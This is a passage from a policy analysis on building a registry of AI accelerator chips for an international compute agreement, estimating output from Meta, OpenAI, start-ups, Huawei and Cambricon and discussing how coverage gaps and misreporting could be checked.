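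Some of the increase may come from a change in number format. Meta gives the newest chips' speed in 4-bit operations. If it used 8-bit operations for MTIA 300, the 25-fold increase in speed would be a 12.5-fold increase in TPP, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A registry should ask Meta for each generation's TPP as well as the number of chips.

Meta has always used its MTIA chips partly to choose which posts and adverts people see. BIS exempts such commercial recommender systems from its remote-access rule. A compute agreement shouldn't exempt chips on the same basis, because Meta (2026) says new MTIA generations will handle generative AI as well as recommendations. Meta could move a chip from one job to the other without buying, selling or shipping anything.

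In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership through 2029. According to TechSpot, Meta committed to an initial gigawatt of MTIA capacity and plans to reach several gigawatts, while Broadcom works on chip design, advanced packaging and networking. If each MTIA chip needed 1.74 kilowatts, as the Maia 300 does, a gigawatt would support about 575,000 chips. If each needed half as much power, a gigawatt would support about 1.15 million.

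Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) notes that Meta will also keep buying other companies' chips. It already has accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, and it reportedly uses Google's TPUs. An inspector who relied on designers' records would need at least four sets to work out what Meta holds, and even then might not know which TPUs Meta rents. One inventory from Meta would be easier to obtain, and the inspector could check it against the designers' records.

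### Newer programs outside China

The table separates chips that companies are making or selling from those they have only announced. It covers the main programs outside China that earlier estimates leave out, but it isn't complete. Intel, Qualcomm and Tesla, for example, also design AI chips.

| Company | In use, in production or on sale in 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Maia 300, from 2027 |
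| Meta | Hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips | MTIA 450 in early 2027; MTIA 500 by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | First Jalapeño chips | Large volumes from 2027; a chip partnership with Samsung |
| Anthropic | None | A chip-design team |
| Cerebras | Wafer-Scale Engine | – |
| d-Matrix | Corsair | – |
| FuriosaAI | RNGD | More than double the 2026 output |
| Axelera AI | Europa | – |

OpenAI is the furthest along of the AI developers. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference chip designed with Broadcom, and the first samples were already running in OpenAI's laboratory. Broadcom's revenue for the quarter to 2 August included some sales of the chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom expected commercial use by the end of the year, while OpenAI expected significant volume in 2027. OpenAI aims for 10 gigawatts of computing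 from its custom chips by 2029, which would mean more than 5 million chips if each used as much power as a Maia 300.

Several companies will hold records of each of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips. OpenAI sets the design, Broadcom turns it into a manufacturable chip, and Celestica works on the boards and racks. Some of the chips will go into Microsoft's data centres, but OpenAI has not said which company will own those. Microsoft could therefore have Jalapeños in its buildings that don't appear in its purchase records, next to its own Maia chips that run OpenAI's models.

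OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the foundry, and used OpenAI's own models for part of the work. If other companies can do the same, an official list of chip designs that governments update once a year could miss a chip that went from idea to production between updates.

Anthropic's program is at a much earlier stage. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, that the company had not committed to a design. Anthropic confirmed on 5 August that it was building a chip team, according to Liu (2026) in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*. The company has nothing to report yet, but the people running a registry should know about the program before the first chips arrive.

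The start-ups are merchant designers, so they will have invoices, but their volumes still seem small. Martin reports that FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, planned to make 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026. Even if each card matched an H100, they would be only 0.1% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. But they would be enough for 1,250 clusters of 16, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered. D-Matrix said in June that it was increasing production for large cloud companies, neoclouds and AI laboratories.

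Cerebras makes each of its processors from most of a silicon wafer, and its new rack holds three of them, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. If a registry recorded only the number of packages, Cerebras would look negligible however fast its chips were.

Axelera, a Dutch company, sells its Europa chip on ready-made cards or by itself for customers to put on their own boards. Axelera's records would show who bought the loose chips, but might not show what the finished products were called or who bought those products.

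### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of all accelerators, by number or computing power, that designers report. If designers report *R* H100-equivalents and the true total is *T*, coverage is *R* ÷ *T*.

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Google's TPUs supplied nearly a fifth, so reports from Nvidia and Google would together cover about 80%. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how much each further designer adds. This table uses the third quarter of 2024, when Nvidia's share was similar:

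| Designers reporting | Share of computing power | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 48% |
| + Google | 76% | 74% |
| + AMD | 89% | 80% |
| + Amazon | 97% | 95% |
| + Huawei | 100% | 100% |

The Amazon figure here is lower than in Epoch AI's original data, which assumed 125,000 Trainium2s a quarter in 2024. After Amazon's statement, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the year to about 300,000, or 75,000 a quarter.

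Cheng's 2024 registry proposal relied mainly on Nvidia and AMD, which supplied 75% of the computing power in that quarter but only 55% of the chips. The difference comes mostly from Google's and Amazon's older chips, which were numerous and slow. An agreement that limited the number of chips would need reports from in-house programs even more than one that limited computing power.

The last row reaches 100% because Epoch AI's total includes only these five designers' chips. Any chips that Microsoft and Meta made for themselves are missing from both *R* and *T*. If the five designers reported 20 million H100-equivalents and other programs had made another 1 million, true coverage would be 95%, but the table would still show 100%.

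Inspectors can't find this error from designers' reports, even if every company is honest. If the packaging plants had finished 21 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would at least know that 1 million were unaccounted for.

Even a high percentage of coverage can also leave out many chips. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at about 20 million chips, so 98% coverage would miss 400,000. If those were all Blackwells, they would have as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. That is roughly twice what Epoch AI's central estimate implies for Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the world's largest AI data centres.

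It matters who has the missing chips. One company with all 400,000 could train a leading AI model, but if 40 start-ups had each sold 10,000 of them to hundreds of small customers, few of those customers could. Coverage would be 98% in both cases, so a registry should also estimate the largest holding that could be missing.

If the registry keeps missing 2% of total computing power, it will leave out more each year as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would reach 66 million in a year, and the missing 2% would grow from 400,000 to 1.3 million. To keep the gap at 400,000, the registry would have to raise its coverage from 98% to 99.4%.

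### Ways to close the gap

The parties could require detailed reports only from designers whose annual chip output exceeds a threshold, measured in total computing power. This would spare small start-ups the cost of compliance and give inspectors fewer reports to check.

The drawback is that small amounts can add up. If *n* designers each stay just below a threshold of *L*, up to *n* × *L* could go unreported each year. With 40 exempt designers and a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the total could reach 400,000. Reducing that maximum to 100,000 would require a threshold of 2,500.

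The threshold should apply to a company's total output in TPP. If it applied only to the speed of each chip, a designer could avoid it by selling a larger number of slower chips. If it applied to the number of chips, a company like Cerebras could stay below it while supplying a lot of computing power. The parties would also need to include subsidiaries' output in the total, or a designer could avoid the threshold by dividing its production between several companies.

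Exempt designers should still have to declare that their output is below the limit. Otherwise inspectors couldn't tell a small program from a large one that had failed to report.

**Reports by design partners.** Broadcom works for Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it could report on chips from three programs. Marvell works with Amazon and Google, Alchip with Amazon, and MediaTek with Google. Reports from these four firms would cover a large share of custom chips, and the firms could add new customers to their reports as they took them on.

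A partner can report quantities only if it orders or sells the chips, and it can't report on programs that don't use it. Customers can also change suppliers. OpenAI disclosed its partnership with Samsung in September 2026, although *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) questions whether Samsung took any work from Broadcom. If Samsung makes chips for OpenAI, Broadcom's report won't include them.

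Confidentiality would be a serious problem because Broadcom's report would contain chip volumes for Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete with each other. A leak of that report would do more damage than a leak of any one company's data. A false report could also hide chips from all three programs at once, so each customer should confirm its own part. Google, for instance, could confirm how many TPUs it received without seeing Meta's entries.

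The agreement could require designers to register each new accelerator before a foundry starts making it. Each entry would give the specifications, the foundry, the packaging plant and the company placing the order. Tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the foundry, would be a natural deadline because the foundry can't make the chip without it. BIS already vets chip designers, but it approves companies, so its list doesn't show which chips each one is making.

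This is probably the best way to find new programs, because the foundry could refuse any design without a registration number. It would also help with chips like Maia 300, which combines several smaller dies, some made by TSMC on a 2-nanometre process and others on a 3-nanometre one. A registry that recorded only dies might list parts of the same accelerator as separate products, or fail to show that several modest dies form a powerful chip. Each entry should therefore describe the finished package and list its dies.

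Requiring registration of every chip design would burden the whole industry and mostly collect information about products other than AI accelerators, which are less than 1% of high-end chips by the estimate Belfield cites. The parties could limit the rule to packages with more than 30 billion transistors, the threshold BIS normally uses in its foundry rule. That would cover Maia 200, which has over 140 billion, but it would also include some large processors for personal computers and servers.

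Companies would also have to reveal chips months before announcing them. A simple notification would take little time, but a 60-day review would add more than a fifth to the length of a nine-month project like Jalapeño.

A registration number doesn't show whether anyone has made the chip or how many they have made, so foundries and packaging plants would have to attach it to their production figures. Every advanced foundry would also have to take part. If TSMC enforced the rule and Samsung didn't, a designer could avoid registration by having its chips made at Samsung.

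The cheapest useful combination is probably to register all large accelerator designs and require quantities, from whoever orders production, only above a low threshold.

### Whether a few companies will still be enough

Much of this would be unnecessary if a few companies continued to order nearly all AI chips, and there is good evidence that they might. Bloomberg Intelligence expects Nvidia to keep 70–75% of the AI chip market until 2030, according to TechNews' *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片！微軟、Google、Meta 全入局，圍攻輝達 AI 霸權* (2026). Nvidia also booked more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS packaging output for 2026. Most start-ups are tiny compared with Nvidia, and some announced programs will be late or fail.

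The number of programs can also grow much faster than the number of foundry customers. Broadcom orders TPUs from TSMC. If it also orders the MTIA and Jalapeño chips, TSMC has one customer for three programs. Governments could then get most of the production figures from a handful of companies, even if dozens were designing chips.

Nvidia's market share is a poor guide to coverage, though, if Bloomberg Intelligence means a share of revenue. Custom chips supply more computing power per dollar, because a cloud company doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Per H100-equivalent, a GB300 costs about $17,000 at Epoch AI's middle price, while a TPU v7 costs Google about $5,200. If the rest of the market paid the same as Google, Nvidia could have 70–75% of revenue and only 42–48% of new computing power. This is an extreme case, since AMD's chips cost more, as do TPUs sold to outside customers, but it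 shows that a stable revenue share doesn't rule out a large shift to custom chips.

The best evidence would be the packaging plants' output by customer and chip model, converted to H100-equivalents. Inspectors could rank the customers and see how much computing power went to those outside the largest five or six. A few reports would probably be enough if that remainder was 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, but they wouldn't be if it was 1 million, even if the largest customers had 98% of the total.

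Memory makers' invoices could provide a second estimate by showing how much high-bandwidth memory went to customers outside the main group, but this estimate would miss accelerators that use little such memory.

Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish these figures, so for now outsiders have to watch the large new programs. Microsoft's will be the most informative in 2027. If Microsoft deploys a million Maia 300s, a registry that leaves it out would miss more computing power than one that leaves out Amazon's Trainium2s. The case for relying on a few designers will look stronger if Microsoft deploys only 100,000, at least until OpenAI's chips ship in large numbers.

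## Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers

BIS can ask Nvidia for its records and make TSMC vet its customers, but it can't require a report from Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish how many Ascend accelerators it ships. Outside estimates for a single year differ by a factor of four.

### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest figure came from US Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the year's shipments at 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The research firm IDC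 later put the number at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein.

Most of these chips were 910Bs, which have one processor die, or newer 910Cs, which have two. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion, in which a 910B equals about 0.35 H100s and a 910C about 0.77.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100-equivalents |
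|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 or fewer | 150,000 or fewer |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| IDC | – | – | 812,000 | – |

SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it represents about 40% more computing power because it includes many more 910Cs.

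Commerce's figure may differ from the others partly because they counted different things. Epoch AI suggests that Commerce counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude many Ascends. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. A teardown described by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in a 910C, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Kessler also spoke of production capacity, while SemiAnalysis and IDC counted shipments. A company that can make 200,000 chips a year could ship 800,000 if it had a large enough stock of foreign parts.

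But the 200,000 figure doesn't fit this explanation very well. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to make dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025, so a count based on Chinese dies would be far above 200,000. A count of chips that also had Chinese high-bandwidth memory would probably be far below 200,000, since China made very little of that memory before 2026. Commerce may instead have had a much lower estimate of SMIC's output.

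Revenue also supports the higher estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. That works out to about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000 chips, or $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The second price is about what Nvidia charges for a GB200, which is more than three times as fast as a 910C. This check is rough because the revenue may include complete systems.

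### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. This matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million "high-end" accelerators, with Huawei supplying more than half, or over 1.06 million. IDC counted 572,000 Ascends in the first half of the year, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

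An earlier, similar figure of 1.6 million is for dies rather than packages. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarises a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. The 910Cs, at two dies each, would use 1.2 million of those dies. If the other 400,000 all went into single-die chips, Huawei would have 1 million packages.

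Huawei has also shown how a designer can make an outside forecast obsolete. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that, without more foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026. Huawei seems to have got around this limit with the Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026 and probably uses a slower and more plentiful type of memory. Epoch AI estimates the year's production as follows:

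| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly from the Chinese company CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of the Ascends made in 2026 may therefore contain no high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors who identified AI chips by that memory, as the notes to MIRI's draft treaty suggest doing, could miss 750,000 Ascends. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result "highly speculative".

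After years of secrecy, Huawei now publishes detailed plans for its chips, according to TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company openly admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. Roadmaps would help an agreement's parties decide which chips to cover, but they can't replace production figures.

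### Cambricon's published figures

Cambricon, a Beijing designer listed in Shanghai, publishes how many units it produces and sells, which Huawei and most American designers don't. Its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, a difference of 10,237.

The totals cover all product lines, including small "edge" chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 7,200 edge chips in 2025, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s, its main AI accelerator.

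That subtraction rests on an uncertain assumption. Cambricon sold about 39,000 units in 2024 but made only about 25,000, and Epoch AI assumes the other 14,000 were edge chips. Some could have been older accelerators sold from stock. The effect on the 2025 figure is probably small. Even if Cambricon sold no edge chips that year, it can't have sold more than 117,436 accelerators, unless some of the "units" were servers with several chips inside. IDC's figure for Cambricon is about 116,000, although IDC may have relied on the annual report.

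The Siyuan 590's speed is less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit speed figure that makes each chip equal to 0.26 H100s, so the 110,232 chips equal about 29,000 H100s. A published 16-bit figure would raise that to about 38,000.

The two totals also don't show who has the chips. Cambricon disclosed that one customer, which it didn't name, provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Analysts widely assume that the customer was TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year.

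For 2026, outsiders must again estimate shipments from revenue. 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), Cambricon's unaudited third-quarter report, gives revenue of 9.53 billion yuan for January to September. At the 2025 average price of about 58,760 yuan, that would be 162,000 chips, including about 102,000 in the first half. This first-half estimate is close to IDC's, which gives Cambricon 5% of a market of roughly 2 million chips, or about 100,000. But Cambricon had reportedly aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026. To reach that, it would need to sell more than 300,000 in the last quarter.

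Sales may also be falling behind production. *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026) reports that Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan to 11.67 billion in the same nine months. Much of this is probably memory, wafers and other parts. If all of the increase were finished accelerators, it would be at least 114,000 units that do not appear in sales. The next annual report should make this clearer if Cambricon again publishes both units produced and units sold.

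### Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance

Huawei supplied about half of the 1.65 million accelerator cards that IDC says Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Two of the next three largest suppliers were the chip units of large internet companies, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. The 2026 figures below, except Huawei's, come from applying IDC's rounded market shares to a total of 2 million, so each could be off by about 10,000.

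| Designer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 80,000 | 60,000 |

These counts depend heavily on what IDC means by an accelerator. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, up 136% from 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's total. If both firms counted Huawei's chips in roughly the same way, DIGITIMES must have left out most of the other companies' chips as too slow. Counts of T-Head's and Kunlunxin's chips under an agreement could vary in the same way unless it set a clear threshold in TPP.

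Alibaba and Baidu can also put their own chips in their own data centres. As with Amazon's Trainium, there would be no outside sale to check, so an inspector would need the foundry's records. SMIC makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and has made large volumes of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Chinese designers have also used foreign foundries. Samsung announced in 2019 that it would manufacture Baidu's first Kunlun chip, and Reuters reported in 2024 that ByteDance was developing an accelerator with Broadcom for TSMC to make. BIS's foundry rule has since made such orders much harder to place, which should push more of this production to SMIC.

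Counting chips at SMIC would once have covered most of the Chinese total, but Huawei is moving towards manufacturing its own chips. Geopolitechs, citing the Financial Times, describes three Huawei fabs under construction whose combined capacity would exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. If Huawei owns the fab, it will keep both the designer's and the foundry's records, so a match between them will be much weaker evidence that they are accurate.

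### Reasons to give a high or low number

Huawei currently benefits from looking successful. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei conceded that market-share data are hard to collect. IDC's count for the first half of the year was higher for Nvidia (678,000) than for Huawei (572,000). Xu may have been referring to a later period or to revenue.

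Chinese officials can use a high figure to argue that US export controls have failed. Similarly, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), published in November by the state-run Global Times, presented the companies' results as progress towards self-sufficiency. A low figure can also help China, because it makes the country look less threatening and weakens the case for tightening the memory controls that Beijing has asked Washington to relax.

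American figures also come from interested parties. Kessler gave his 200,000 figure to lawmakers who were worried that China was catching up, and a low number made his department's controls look effective. He did warn the lawmakers against "a false sense of security". Nvidia has the opposite incentive. Jensen Huang has complained that the controls force the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, and that argument is stronger if Huawei can fill the orders. Patel and colleagues, who reject the 200,000 figure, also have a policy to defend, since their report calls for stricter controls on memory.

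An agreement that capped each country's computing power would change these incentives. Each government would want a low count of its own chips and a high count of the other's. Huawei's earlier boasts about sales might help inspectors, who could ask why it declared fewer chips than it had announced selling.

### What each government would need to see

The hardest case for inspectors is a government that controls every company in the supply chain. If Beijing told Huawei, SMIC and a packaging plant to leave the same 150,000 chips out of their reports, the three sets of records would still match. So Washington would need evidence from sources Beijing doesn't control, and Beijing would need similarly independent evidence about Nvidia, TSMC and Google.

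Foreign memory provides some of this evidence for older Ascends. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of them from Samsung and more than half in the month before US controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. South Korean sales records could therefore set a rough upper limit on the number of 910Cs without relying on Huawei's own reports. But Epoch AI estimates that only about a third of the Ascends made in 2026 use foreign memory, and the share should keep falling as CXMT expands. It would be better to collect the Korean records soon, while they still cover much of the stock.

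For new chips, the other side, or inspectors both sides trust, would have to count packages at the plants, including any lines Huawei runs itself. China would presumably demand the same access to the plants in Taiwan that package Nvidia's chips, which again raises the question of Taiwan's status.

The opening declaration should include parts as well as finished chips. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei could have ended 2025 with enough unused dies for 370,000 to 700,000 more Ascend chips. A declaration that covered only finished chips could be accurate and still omit these dies, which would need only memory and packaging.

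An honest declaration would also be incriminating. Huawei would have to list dies it got from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese cloud companies would have to list smuggled Nvidia GPUs. They are unlikely to do so if American prosecutors can use the list. The agreement could let each side declare chips and parts without saying how it got them, or promise not to penalise anyone for what they declare by a certain date. American officials might find either provision hard to accept, but without one the registry would be missing hundreds of thousands of chips from the start.

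Each government could check part of the other's declaration against numbers it already has. Nvidia knows how many H20s and H200s it has legally sold to China, so the US government could check whether roughly that many appear in the Chinese owners' reports. A match would not prove that the declaration of Ascends was complete, but a large shortfall would be a good reason to doubt it. The two governments should exchange declarations at the same time, so that neither can adjust its figures to fit what the other seems to know.

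The two sides would probably also disagree about how much error to allow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. If Huawei left half of its output out of its reports, the missing 440,000 H100-equivalents would equal about a week of Nvidia's production. If Nvidia left out 5%, the missing chips would have more computing power than all the Ascend chips made that year combined. China could reasonably insist on a much smaller percentage error in the American reports than in its own, while the United States would worry that 440,000 H100-equivalents are enough to fill a very large secret data centre.
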